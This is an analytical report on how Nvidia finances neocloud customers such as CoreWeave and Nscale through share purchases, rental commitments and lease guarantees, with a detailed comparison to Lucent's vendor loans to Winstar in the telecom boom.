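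A long customer contract protects the neocloud from such a fall only if the customer can pay, so lenders care a lot about who the customer is. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, finance chief Colette Kress said that lenders typically want a single long-term customer to commit to a data center's entire capacity before they will finance it without outside help. A neocloud that would rather rent to many small companies has trouble meeting that condition.

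### Where Nvidia comes in

Nvidia can buy shares in a neocloud, which gives the neocloud cash to contribute as its own money alongside a loan. Nvidia can also promise to rent chips that nobody else wants.

Nvidia calls these promises AI cloud agreements. The neocloud buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to renting some of the capacity. The neocloud may stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better rate, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity. The commitment gives the neocloud a minimum income, and in return Nvidia can receive a share of what the neocloud earns above that minimum. "We get paid twice," Kress told analysts, once for the hardware and again from the neocloud's rental income.

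Nvidia also signs data center leases that it expects to pass on to other companies, and it guarantees leases that neoclouds have signed. The table shows the amounts Nvidia disclosed as of July 26, 2026.

| Nvidia's role | What the neocloud gains | When Nvidia loses money | Amount disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Cash | The shares fall | No separate total for neoclouds |
| Tenant of unused capacity | A minimum income | Nobody else will pay the minimum rent | $36 billion |
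| Leaseholder | A building it can take over | Nobody takes over the lease | $20 billion |
| Guarantor of leases | A building its own credit might not secure | The neocloud defaults | $3.5 billion |

Nvidia does not name the companies that will take over the $20 billion of leases, so some may be AI laboratories or other customers. The leases run for about 15 years and start in Nvidia's fiscal years 2028 and 2029, roughly calendar 2027 and 2028.

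Nvidia had committed another $29 billion to renting cloud computing for its own research, including its Nemotron language models and its software for self-driving vehicles. Some of that rent may go to the same neoclouds, but Nvidia wants that computing for itself, whereas under an AI cloud agreement it hopes other customers will use the chips.

### CoreWeave

Nvidia is a supplier, customer and shareholder of CoreWeave, an American company that went public in March 2025. CoreWeave also has large customers with strong credit, such as Meta, which agreed in September 2025 to pay it up to about $14.2 billion through 2031.

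That same month, CoreWeave disclosed an order from Nvidia with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Through April 13, 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity CoreWeave cannot sell to its own customers. The order averages a little under $1 billion a year, though Nvidia may pay much less if CoreWeave finds other customers.

In January 2026, Nvidia bought about 23 million CoreWeave shares for $2 billion, at $87.20 each. The next month, CoreWeave forecast capital expenditure of $30 billion to $35 billion for 2026. If two thirds of that went on equipment and all the equipment came from Nvidia, Nvidia's investment would equal 9% to 10% of CoreWeave's equipment spending, within the range estimated for Meta.

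Although the percentages are similar, Meta could replace the money much more easily than CoreWeave could. Meta's operations generate almost enough cash to cover its capital expenditure. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Even if CoreWeave had no costs, a year of sales at that pace would cover less than half of its planned spending, so it has to keep raising the rest from lenders and shareholders.

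### What went wrong in October

On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 10% during trading as doubts returned about whether AI data centers could support so much debt, according to IT-Times' *CoreWeave-Aktie bricht ein* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* that shares of other neoclouds and of Oracle, which has also borrowed heavily to build data centers, fell the same day.

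CoreWeave's chief executive tried to reassure investors by pointing to the company's strong backlog of contracted revenue, but its shares and bonds fell further on October 15. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) called the decline "one of the deepest crises of investor confidence yet" in the AI buildout.

CoreWeave has to buy and install chips before it receives most of the revenue in its backlog, so a backlog could not settle the matter. A bigger backlog means CoreWeave must raise more money first. If lenders demand higher interest, a contract that looked profitable when CoreWeave signed it may become unprofitable.

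In November, CoreWeave raised its forecast but ruled out new unsecured debt for now. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular chips or contracts if the borrower fails, so they worry first when its prospects weaken. CoreWeave can still borrow against chips that a customer has agreed to rent, but it will find it harder to buy chips before it has a customer, which is when Nvidia's promise to rent unused capacity is most valuable. One analyst quoted by Dina called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

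Nvidia's direct losses were small. If the shares it bought in January had lost half their value, it would have lost $1 billion, less than 1% of a quarter's revenue. But Nvidia's own stock fell 6.61% that week, according to *Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens* (Sirois, 2026). That is a loss of $66 billion for each trillion dollars of Nvidia's market value.

AMD fell 13.05% in the same week, about twice as much as Nvidia. Sirois contrasts Nvidia's support for its customers with AMD's model, which he describes as having no disclosed financing. AMD does have lease guarantees of up to $4.1 billion, but they are far smaller than Nvidia's. Investors probably feared mainly that neoclouds would buy fewer chips, since fear of losses on guarantees should have hurt Nvidia's stock more than AMD's. However, AMD's stock was also more expensive relative to its earnings, so it had further to fall.

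Nvidia could lose a lot of revenue if neoclouds ordered less. Its sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, a group that includes neoclouds, almost tripled from a year earlier to $47.5 billion in the quarter ending October 25, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If neoclouds accounted for half of these sales and cut their purchases by a quarter, Nvidia would lose about $6 billion of revenue a quarter. It would still have to honor its $390 billion of orders for memory and other supplies.

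### Nscale and the smaller neoclouds

Nscale is a British company that also builds data centers in Norway, Portugal and the United States. In August, Kress named Nscale, CoreWeave and Amsterdam-based Nebius as companies that Nvidia had helped "build entire infrastructure businesses".

Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest £500 million (about $680 million) in Nscale. It also joined later funding rounds, including one in March 2026 that raised $2 billion from several investors. Because Nscale is private, outsiders know less about its debts and about what Nvidia has promised it than they do about CoreWeave.

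In October 2025, Nscale agreed to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 Nvidia GPUs. If each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment cost $50,000, the order would cost $10 billion, and Nvidia's £500 million would cover about 7% of it.

Microsoft is one of the safest tenants for a lender, so Nscale could probably have financed those chips without Nvidia's investment or guarantees. Nvidia's backing may have helped Nscale, a young company, win Microsoft's business. But Microsoft announced its first large projects with Nscale in the same week as Nvidia's investment, so it is hard to tell which helped bring about the other.

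Nvidia's other dealings in 2026 include a developer as well as neoclouds.

| Company | What it does | Nvidia's support | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Neocloud | $2 billion investment | Announced in March |
| Firmus | Australian neocloud | Possible investment | In talks in October |
| SB Energy | Developer of OpenAI's Ohio campus | $1.5 billion investment | Announced in August |
| Unnamed listed companies | Not disclosed | Nvidia holds warrants on $4.8 billion of their shares | Received between late April and late July |

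Nvidia (2026) announced its investment in SB Energy, the Ohio campus's landlord, together with its guarantee of the tenant's rent.

Nvidia's warrants give it the right to buy shares in the companies, whereas AMD gave warrants to its customer, Meta. Nvidia valued its warrants at $824 million in July. It gains if the companies prosper and does not have to buy anything if they fail. Nvidia does not explain what it gave in exchange, but a supplier that provides credit support could reasonably ask for warrants as part of its fee.

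Of the companies in the table, Firmus comes closest to having been turned away by other investors. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus after it failed to float its shares. Meta, by contrast, had far more orders for its shares than it could fill. If Nvidia does invest and Firmus spends the money on Nvidia's chips, there will be a good but not conclusive argument that those sales depended on Nvidia's investment. A flotation can also fail over price or timing, and October was a bad month to sell shares in a neocloud.

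### What the $118 billion covers

As of October 25, Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion under its guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). Up to $105 billion of this is for the Ohio campus of OpenAI, which is an AI lab rather than a neocloud. At most about $13 billion could therefore be for neoclouds.

| | Disclosed in August | As of October 25 |
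|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | $105.0 billion | $105 billion |
| Other guarantees | $3.5 billion | About $13 billion |
| Maximum total | $108.5 billion | $118 billion |
| Paid so far | Not stated | Nothing |

The smaller part grew much faster, almost quadrupling in three months. Some of the increase may also be for a laboratory, because Kress said in August that Nvidia would provide credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for a second laboratory that she did not name.

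In its August filing, Nvidia describes these promises as guarantees of rent and electricity payments. They let a developer borrow to build because it can count on the rent. News reports often call them loan guarantees, but Nvidia does not promise to repay the loans that neoclouds take out to buy chips.

The $118 billion also excludes the $36 billion that Nvidia has committed to renting unused capacity and the $20 billion of leases it expects to pass on. These two sums and the guarantees disclosed in August total $164.5 billion. The Information's total of more than $170 billion probably includes all three, plus some of Nvidia's shareholdings. If so, about 60% of the money described in its headline as going to neoclouds is support for OpenAI.

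The cost to Nvidia is likely to be far below $118 billion. The Ohio guarantees take effect in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the amount at risk in each phase to fall over the lease. The older guarantees for neoclouds last five to seven years and shrink as the neoclouds pay their landlords. Those neoclouds had also set aside $712 million in escrow, so Nvidia's net exposure on the $3.5 billion was about $2.8 billion.

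Kress explained the conditions of the Ohio guarantee in November. It applies only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). She also said Nvidia would remain selective about what it financed, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

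These conditions protect Nvidia from paying rent on a campus that never opens, but protect it less if a tenant moves in and runs out of money several years into its lease. They mostly clarified Nvidia's August disclosure that each guarantee generally starts with its lease.

Requiring a customer to arrange its own financing does not establish that its project could have raised the money alone. A lender may approve the loan because it knows that Nvidia's guarantee will follow, and the lender and Nvidia can sign on the same day, each relying on the other.

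### Why a promise can go further than shares

Suppose a neocloud wants to build a $10 billion data center and has $2 billion of its own. Customers have signed up for 60% of the capacity, but the lender won't provide the other $8 billion until reliable tenants have committed to 80%. Nvidia promises to rent another 20% if nobody else does, at a maximum cost of $2 billion over the life of the agreement. The lender then releases the $8 billion, and the neocloud buys Nvidia's chips.

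If Nvidia bought $2 billion of shares instead, the neocloud could buy another $2 billion of equipment. To buy more, it would need a lender willing to finance a data center with 40% of its capacity unsold. New shares make a loan safer because shareholders lose their money before the lender does, and some lenders would accept that protection in place of a tenant. If the lender insists on a tenant, Nvidia's promise supports more purchases than the same sum spent on shares.

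Nvidia also keeps its cash when it makes a $2 billion guarantee instead of buying $2 billion of shares, so it can still invest the money elsewhere or make another guarantee for the next neocloud. Five such guarantees could support $50 billion of data centers before Nvidia paid anything. Its maximum exposure would then be $10 billion, but lenders would accept the guarantees as long as they believed Nvidia could pay.

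The funding share is zero for all five data centers, and Nvidia's accounts also show little of the support. Nvidia treats its lease guarantees for neoclouds as derivatives and reported in its August filing that their fair value was not significant. That is reasonable when default looks unlikely, but it means the accounts show little of the risk until default becomes more likely.

### Why the losses come in a slump

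Suppose Nvidia has promised the neocloud with 100,000 chips that it will rent half of them at $2 an hour each if no one else will. While the market rent is $3, the neocloud rents out every chip to other customers, and Nvidia pays nothing and may collect a share of the revenue.

If the market rent falls to $1, the neocloud will hand Nvidia the full 50,000 chips the deal allows. Nvidia pays $876 million a year for them. It can rent them to someone else for half that, losing $438 million, or leave them idle and lose the whole amount.

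Nvidia's promise may not save the neocloud. With half its chips earning $2 an hour and the other half $1, it takes in $1.3 billion a year against costs of about $2 billion. It would probably default on its loan, and if Nvidia had also guaranteed the lease, the landlord would turn to Nvidia for the rent.

The lender would take the chips and try to sell them, but buyers would base their offers on the rent they expect the chips to earn. Resale values would therefore fall with rents, just when several lenders might be selling. Nvidia might also have to make good on several promises at once, because the same fall in rents could hurt many of the companies it backs.

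Even so, Nvidia could profit from this customer. At a gross margin of 75%, it made a gross profit of $3.75 billion on the $5 billion sale. If the promise to rent made that sale possible, Nvidia could pay rent on half the chips while they sat idle for more than four years before using up that profit. The lender, which financed most of the purchase, would do much worse than Nvidia. If the neocloud would have bought the chips anyway, Nvidia's payments are a loss.

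### Nvidia's defense

"We know some will call this circular financing," Kress told analysts in August about Nvidia's support for AI laboratories. "We see it differently." Her argument for the neoclouds is mainly that demand is strong. Nvidia expected their installed capacity to reach 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier, and she said customers were using all the Nvidia chips in every cloud the company supplies.

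That is good evidence that neoclouds are not buying chips merely to please their supplier. Because chips are scarce, Nvidia's support for neoclouds has probably added little to its total sales in 2026.

Today's chip shortage is a poor guide to whether other tenants will want the capacity when Nvidia might have to pay for it, because most of Nvidia's promises apply later. Nvidia expects chips to remain scarce at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. Only $6 billion of its $36 billion in rental commitments falls due by then. The rest comes afterward, as do nearly all the payments on the $20 billion of leases and the whole of the Ohio guarantee.

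Nvidia also argues that it does not make loans and that "independent capital still underwrites every deal on its own merits". Lenders risk their own money on the part that Nvidia has not promised to cover, so they have a reason to check the neocloud's plans. But Kress said that Nvidia's minimum payment "gives lenders the confidence to underwrite the project". Both statements can be true only if Nvidia's promise counts as one of the project's merits, in which case a lender's approval reflects Nvidia's credit as well as the neocloud's prospects.

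Defenders of these deals also argue that the chips can be reused. Nvidia's GPUs run almost any AI model, so if one neocloud fails, a competitor can take over its equipment. This argument is persuasive when the neocloud fails through its own mistakes, such as building too slowly or borrowing on bad terms. It is much less persuasive if GPU rental prices have fallen across the market, because the competitor would have empty capacity too.

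Nvidia has a commercial reason to support neoclouds even if this does not inflate demand. Kress suggested that without Nvidia's minimum payment, a neocloud would have to commit all its capacity to one long-term customer, often a hyperscaler, instead of renting to startups, enterprises and governments. Many hyperscalers design chips that compete with Nvidia's, while these smaller customers have no interest in doing so. Sales to national AI projects, mostly through regional neoclouds, more than tripled in a year. The support may therefore affect who uses Nvidia's chips more than how many Nvidia sells.

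In the same quarter, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by 13% and its sales to everyone else by 25%. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) argued that Nvidia was funding the buyers behind the faster growth. As evidence, he cited $581 billion of commitments and investments, and a rise in the average time customers took to pay, from 45 days to 60.

Neither figure provides much information about neoclouds. Kress attributed the slower payments to large purchases by certain customers with investment-grade credit, which most neoclouds lack. Almost half of the $581 billion was $279 billion that Nvidia had promised its own suppliers at the time, which supports chip production rather than chip purchases. The difference in growth rates is more informative, but faster growth among smaller customers would also occur if demand for AI were spreading.

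Nvidia can afford its promises to neoclouds. In fiscal 2029, the most expensive single year it lists for its rental commitments, those commitments and the leases would cost at most $9 billion, about 2% of its annual revenue at the latest pace. Staying selective about which neoclouds it supports would be harder. If one failed, its chips would go back on the rental market and lower the rents that the others could charge, so Nvidia might find it cheaper to rescue a weak customer than to let it fail.

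## Lucent's loans to telephone companies and Nvidia's rejection of the comparison

Critics of Nvidia's support for its weaker customers most often cite Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment maker that AT&T spun off in 1996. In the late 1990s, Lucent lent money to young telephone companies to buy its equipment. When several of the companies failed in 2001, Lucent lost money on the loans and lost the customers. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not resemble Lucent.

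### What Lucent lent and lost

The young companies were competing with established local telephone companies and had to build networks before they had many subscribers. According to Lucent Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2001), some customers would consider a supplier only if it provided or arranged long-term financing. Lucent counted the equipment sales as revenue and the customers' debts as assets. It planned to sell the loans to banks and other investors, which would free it to lend more.

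| Fiscal year ending September 30 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.0 billion | $28.9 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Loans and guarantees promised to customers | $7.5 billion | $8.1 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Promises as a share of revenue | 28% | 28% | 25% |
| Amount customers had drawn | $1.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Amount drawn as a share of revenue | 7% | 7% | 14% |
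| Provision for bad debts and customer financing | $0.07 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Cash from operations | −$1.6 billion | −$0.7 billion | −$3.4 billion |

*Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001) quotes the 1999 promises from an earlier annual report. The revenue figures exclude businesses that Lucent had sold or was separating by 2001, so the percentages are higher than investors would have calculated at the time.

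The amounts drawn understate how much Lucent lent because they leave out loans that customers had repaid, or that Lucent had sold, before the year ended. Some deals were also extremely generous. In *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*, Zitron quotes a CNN profile describing Lucent's agreement to finance more than 100% of the equipment purchases of a small company called Pathnet. Pathnet could therefore get the equipment with no money down and have cash left over.

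Lucent's trouble was hard to see from its profits. It earned $2.4 billion from continuing operations in 1999 and $1.4 billion in 2000, but its operations used more cash than they brought in during both years, partly because customers were slow to pay. By September 2000, customers were taking an average of 114 days to pay, 19 days longer than a year earlier.

Redfield, an accountant, read the loan commitments in January 2001 and wrote that "things look okay here" but needed monitoring. He rated Lucent a strong buy for investors who could tolerate risk. By September, Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion its customers had drawn, so it expected to lose about 70% of the money. It added $1.3 billion to its provisions for bad debts and customer financing in fiscal 2002.

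These losses were still a small part of Lucent's collapse. The company lost $14.2 billion in fiscal 2001, excluding the businesses it was separating. Cutting jobs, closing product lines and writing down assets cost $11.4 billion before tax, about five times the provision for bad debts. Lucent had built its business around sales that later disappeared, only some of which its loans had supported.

### Winstar, from credit line to bankruptcy

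Winstar Communications connected office buildings to its telephone and data network by radio, using rooftop antennas. In October 1998, Lucent gave it a $2 billion credit line, although Winstar could owe no more than $500 million at a time. In return, Winstar agreed to buy at least 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that, or pay a surcharge. Lucent took a claim on nearly all of Winstar's assets.

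Lucent had agreed to build the network but could not do all the work, so it hired a Winstar subsidiary. *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*, an opinion by the bankruptcy judge Rosenthal (2005), describes how Winstar borrowed from Lucent to pay Lucent, which then paid the subsidiary. About $325 million reached the subsidiary this way by October 2000. This was the most circular part of the arrangement, and Winstar wanted it for the sake of its own accounts. Lucent could not count the payments as revenue because it did not control the work.

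The financing seemed to have worked in May 2000, when Winstar borrowed $1.15 billion from a group of banks and used it, with other money, to repay the $1.2 billion it owed Lucent. But Lucent wanted to keep a good customer, so it immediately gave Winstar another $2 billion credit line. Under the new terms, Winstar could owe up to $1 billion at a time, and Lucent no longer had a claim on all of Winstar's assets.

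Lucent then used its position as lender to sell Winstar things it did not need. Winstar's purchases were on average eight times as large in the last month of a quarter as in other months, because Lucent was trying to meet its revenue targets. Winstar paid for some goods that never left Lucent's warehouse. In September 2000, Winstar agreed to buy $135 million of software, less than $20 million of which was of value to it. The appeal judgment, *In re Winstar Communications, Inc* (Sloviter, 2009), quotes a Winstar executive who wrote before the deal that there was "not much I can give them that we really need".

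That same month, Lucent's senior executives had lunch with the Bank of New York, hoping it would buy the Winstar loan. The deal fell through. According to Winstar's finance chief, the financial market had collapsed that day.

The year-end purchases had pushed Winstar's debt above $500 million, which allowed Lucent to demand that Winstar refinance it elsewhere. Rosenthal found that Lucent delayed because making the demand before new investors had put in their money would have revealed how weak Winstar was. In December, the German equipment maker Siemens lent Winstar $200 million, and Lucent insisted on receiving the proceeds. Winstar paid Lucent $188.2 million.

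In March 2001, Lucent refused to pay Winstar's subsidiary about $62 million for completed work. Winstar also failed to pay Lucent $75 million of interest, according to Zitron, and filed for bankruptcy on April 18. Lucent claimed nearly $1 billion from what remained of the company. Rosenthal ordered Lucent to return the $188.2 million and placed its claims behind those of Winstar's other creditors. The appeals court agreed that Lucent had been too close to Winstar to keep the payment. A lender normally has a stronger claim than a shareholder, but Lucent weakened its claim by treating Winstar as what Rosenthal called "a captive buyer".

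Lucent's accounting violations were a separate problem from its lending. The SEC, the American markets regulator, described in a complaint against the company undisclosed side agreements and credits that employees had given customers in at least ten transactions in fiscal 2000. Lending to a customer and recording the sale was legal if Lucent could reasonably expect repayment. The Winstar software deal involved both problems, and Lucent later admitted that it had accounted for the deal improperly.

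### Why the loans and the orders failed together

The loans' main weakness was how borrowers were supposed to repay them. Rosenthal found that Lucent expected Winstar to repay by borrowing from other lenders or selling shares, rather than from its subscribers' payments. This worked in May 2000, while investors were enthusiastic, but failed a few months later.

Lucent's sales depended on the same investors. As early as the first quarter of fiscal 2000, it blamed some delayed orders on customers' trouble arranging financing, according to Computerworld's *Lucent Profits Miss Lowered Analyst Estimates*. In the last three months of 2000, its revenue fell 26% from a year earlier. Its finance chief, Deborah Hopkins, said one reason was that Lucent had become more selective about vendor financing, InternetNews reported. Her explanation is some of the best evidence that the loans had increased sales.

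Customers then relied more heavily on the credit Lucent had already promised. Between September 2000 and September 2001, Lucent cut its total commitments by about a third, but the loans its customers had drawn doubled from $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. Winstar failed in April 2001. One.Tel, an Australian mobile company, failed in May, and Lucent ended up owning the network it had built for the company. Winstar, One.Tel and one other customer accounted for about 60% of Lucent's bad-debt provision for the year.

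Lucent's own credit also deteriorated. Standard & Poor's rated its debt A until December 2000, but by August 2001 the debt was below investment grade. Lucent then had to pay more to borrow when its customers most needed its help.

Financially strong customers cut their orders too, so Lucent would have suffered badly even if it had never lent to a startup. Lucent attributed about half of the $6 billion fall in its American sales in fiscal 2001 to its largest customers. AT&T alone, which had bought about $3.4 billion of Lucent's products the year before, spent $1.7 billion less.

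Nortel, Lucent's Canadian competitor, also lent to its customers. Zitron quotes the CNN profile as reporting that Lucent felt it had little choice but to lend because its major competitors were all doing so. Lucent survived until it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, but Nortel, which once made up a third of the value of the Toronto stock market, went bankrupt in 2009. Nortel's loans don't fully explain its bankruptcy, because it also had accounting problems and failed years after the telecom crash. The pressure to match competitors' loans is the more useful comparison today, since AMD, Broadcom and Google also finance customers that Nvidia wants.

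### Nvidia's memo of November 2025

Nvidia wrote its memo in response to an online essay accusing it of a $610 billion circular financing fraud, and to criticism from Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008. The research firm Bernstein published the memo in full, according to *Nvidia Issues Memo Rebutting Skeptical Analyst*. Nvidia rejected comparisons with Lucent, and with Enron and WorldCom, which both collapsed after accounting frauds.

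Nvidia wrote that, unlike Lucent, it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". It said typical vendor financing lets customers pay over several years, while its own customers paid in an average of 53 days. Its operations had generated $23.8 billion of cash in the latest quarter. *Nvidia rebuts Burry-linked fraud allegations in detailed analyst memo* (2025) also reports that Nvidia had invested $3.7 billion in other companies during the quarter and $4.7 billion since the start of its fiscal year. Nvidia had given one guarantee, of up to $860 million, and the other company had put $470 million in escrow to cover it.

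Zitron noticed that Nvidia wrote "We do not disclose any vendor financing arrangements", which is not quite a denial that any exist. But Nvidia also explained where long-term customer debts would appear in its accounts. That whole category was $632 million, about 1% of the $57.0 billion in quarterly revenue that Nvidia (2025) had reported a few days earlier, and was too small to contain hidden loans on anything like Lucent's scale.

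The denial was therefore accurate if vendor financing means only letting customers pay late, but misleading if it also includes investments and guarantees, because Nvidia was already providing both. *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* reports that Burry thought the investments made Nvidia's revenue recognition "suspicious", though Nvidia's investment purchases that quarter equaled only 6.5% of its revenue.

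Nvidia also denied using special-purpose entities, separate companies set up for a single deal, to hide debt as Enron had. Zitron pointed to Nvidia's planned $2 billion investment in such an entity, which would borrow more money, buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to Elon Musk's AI company. The investment would not hide Nvidia's own debt, so the comparison with Enron fails, but it would help pay for Nvidia's own chips.

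Several of the memo's figures are out of date. By October 2026, the single $860 million guarantee had grown into guarantees of up to $118 billion, 137 times as much. Nvidia's share purchases over nine months had risen about twelvefold, to $58.1 billion, while its quarterly revenue had only doubled, from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion. Payment times have changed much less. They fell to 51 days in January, according to Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, and were about 60 days in July, little more than half of Lucent's 114.

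### Cash, promises and the use of the chips

Nvidia is far richer than Lucent was. Lucent's operations were consuming cash at the height of the telecom boom, while Nvidia's free cash flow has been about 98% of its net income since fiscal 2018. The comparison makes Nvidia look slightly better than it should, because Lucent's customer loans reduced its cash from operations, while Nvidia's share purchases appear under investing. But this accounting difference cannot explain the gap, since subtracting the $3.7 billion of share purchases from the $23.8 billion of cash flow in the memo still leaves $20.1 billion for one quarter.

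The size of Nvidia's promises is less reassuring. At the time of the memo, its one guarantee equaled about 0.4% of its annual revenue. The $118 billion it has now promised is about 25% of a year's revenue at the pace of the October 2026 quarter, when it took in $115.8 billion, and is close to the 28% of revenue that Lucent had promised its customers in 2000. Nvidia's promises are less urgent, because most of them cover 20 years of rent and power payments that have not begun, while Lucent's customers could have drawn another $3.9 billion immediately in September 2000.

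Nvidia has also tried to bring in outside lenders earlier than Lucent did. In August 2026, it announced a $500 billion plan with Goldman Sachs, Blackstone, Apollo, KKR, BlackRock and Brookfield to finance computing, partly to win startup customers, according to *Nvidia vs Broadcom* (Yang, 2026). In a release about the plan, Brookfield described the investors as independently underwriting AI infrastructure, meaning they would judge the risks themselves. Lucent made loans first and hoped to sell them later, but it was left holding one of its largest when the Bank of New York deal failed. If the six firms bear the losses on their own loans, Nvidia avoids that problem, though its sales would still depend on lenders being willing to finance its customers.

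There is no evidence that Nvidia makes customers buy chips they cannot use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and the shortage continued in 2026. By contrast, some of the equipment Winstar bought sat in a warehouse, and telecom companies as a group installed far more capacity than their customers needed. High use is only a partial defense, though, because an AI laboratory may be paying for the chips it uses with its investors' money, and those chips will sit idle if it can't raise more.

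### Which customers resemble Winstar

The table compares the largest single form of support for each customer with that customer's annual revenue. Winstar's revenue is Zitron's figure for 1999, and the other revenue figures are a recent quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

| | Annual revenue | Largest support from the supplier | Support compared with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winstar | $0.45 billion | $2 billion credit line | 4.5 times |
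| Meta | $258 billion | $3 billion of shares | 1% |
| CoreWeave | $15 billion | Up to $6.3 billion promise to rent unused capacity | 43% |
| OpenAI | $23 billion | Up to $105 billion guarantee | 4.6 times |

Meta resembles Winstar least. Its operations generate almost enough cash to pay for its data centers, and it cannot default on Nvidia's investment because it does not have to repay money raised by selling shares. Burry has argued that Meta and others exaggerate their profits by assuming that AI chips will last longer than they really will, and that Meta's profits could be overstated by more than 20% later this decade. If he is right, Meta's shares may be worth less than investors think. But spreading the cost of a chip over more years does not change how much cash Meta collects, so it would still be able to pay its suppliers.

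Among Lucent's customers, AT&T is a better match for Meta. It always had the money to pay but cut its purchases by about half in a year. Nvidia would face the risk of a similar cut by Meta even if it owned no Meta shares.

OpenAI's ratio is almost the same as Winstar's, but its guarantee is spread over 20 years. OpenAI also has a popular product and has raised far more from other investors than Winstar did. It resembles Winstar in having weak credit. Anthropic is less like Winstar because its customers already pay it more than it spends on computing.

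The neoclouds' business is the closest match. Like Winstar, they borrow to build capacity and must keep borrowing to grow. In both cases the supplier also promises to be a customer, as Lucent did when it guaranteed Winstar $100 million of business. *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions* (Lopatto, 2025) quotes the view that neoclouds are in effect extensions of Nvidia, because none could exist without it and none makes money.

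That claim is too strong for CoreWeave, which has long contracts with Meta and other strong customers, whereas Winstar was still looking for many of its subscribers when it built its network. The claim is more plausible for neoclouds that have neither such contracts nor willing investors. Firmus, which sought Nvidia's backing after failing to go public, may be one of them.

Nvidia had paid nothing on its guarantees by late October 2026, but that is weak evidence that they are safe. Winstar repaid Lucent in full in May 2000, eleven months before Winstar went bankrupt, and Lucent lent the money out again.

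## How much of Nvidia's demand its own money supports

Nvidia's purchase of Meta shares is too small to explain much of Meta's spending, but Nvidia has backed many other customers, and together those deals could matter a great deal to demand for its chips. According to Osmonbekov, Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October 25, 2026, up from $4.95 billion in the same months of 2025. It spent only slightly more, $61.2 billion, on buying back its own shares.

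The $58.1 billion leaves out the Meta purchase, because the quarter ended the day before Meta announced its offering. Adding the $3 billion would raise the total by 5%.

Nvidia's earlier disclosures are consistent with these figures. Nvidia reported in its August filing that share purchases in the first six months were about $42.4 billion, which leaves $15.7 billion for the next three months. The 2025 figure is close to the $4.7 billion in Nvidia's November 2025 memo. Revenue roughly doubled over the year, so share purchases grew about sixfold relative to revenue.

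### How much could have come back as sales

Some companies Nvidia invests in are not customers. Nvidia says its investments focus on "frontier labs, infrastructure financiers, and other private companies", but does not give the amount for each group. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most advanced AI models. Infrastructure financiers fund data centers and may never buy chips themselves, although their money can pay for chips that others buy.

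Nvidia is also willing to fund its own suppliers. Kress told analysts in November that suppliers were working hard to expand and might need "assistance in terms of capital". The BIS economists would count a stake in a supplier as circular, but a parts maker doesn't use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. The investment can still raise Nvidia's sales by easing the shortage of parts, but the extra chips go to buyers who were already waiting.

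Probably at least half of the $58.1 billion went to customers. In the first six months, Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its private holdings, so it put at most $11.4 billion into listed companies. Its announced investments in Nebius and SB Energy total only $3.5 billion. The most obvious recipients of the rest are OpenAI and Anthropic, which raised far more money than other private AI companies.

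Nvidia's revenue over the nine months was $293.6 billion, including the $115.8 billion it reported for the latest quarter. The table shows how much of that revenue the investments could have funded. Its last column assumes that customers spent two thirds of the invested money on Nvidia's equipment, the share Van Nieuwerburgh estimates for a training campus.

| Part of the $58.1 billion that went to customers | Amount | Share of Nvidia's revenue if customers spent it all on Nvidia's products | Share if they spent two thirds |
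|---|---|---|---|
| All | $58.1 billion | 20% | 13% |
| Three quarters | $43.6 billion | 15% | 10% |
| Half | $29.1 billion | 10% | 7% |

Even these figures are probably too high, because they assume that the money returned to Nvidia within nine months. A laboratory may take years to spend what it raises, and it pays most of that to cloud companies. Nvidia's investments also fell as a share of its revenue, from 24% in the first six months to 14% in the latest quarter.

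The investments look larger when compared with Nvidia's growth. Its quarterly revenue rose by $58.8 billion from a year earlier, while its quarterly investments in shares rose by about $12 billion. If all of that extra money had immediately returned to Nvidia as revenue, it would explain about a fifth of the growth. Judging by growth rates from secwatch.observer, sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises rose by about $31 billion, compared with about $25 billion for hyperscalers. More than half of Nvidia's growth therefore came from the group that includes the neoclouds, where its support is most likely to have made a difference.

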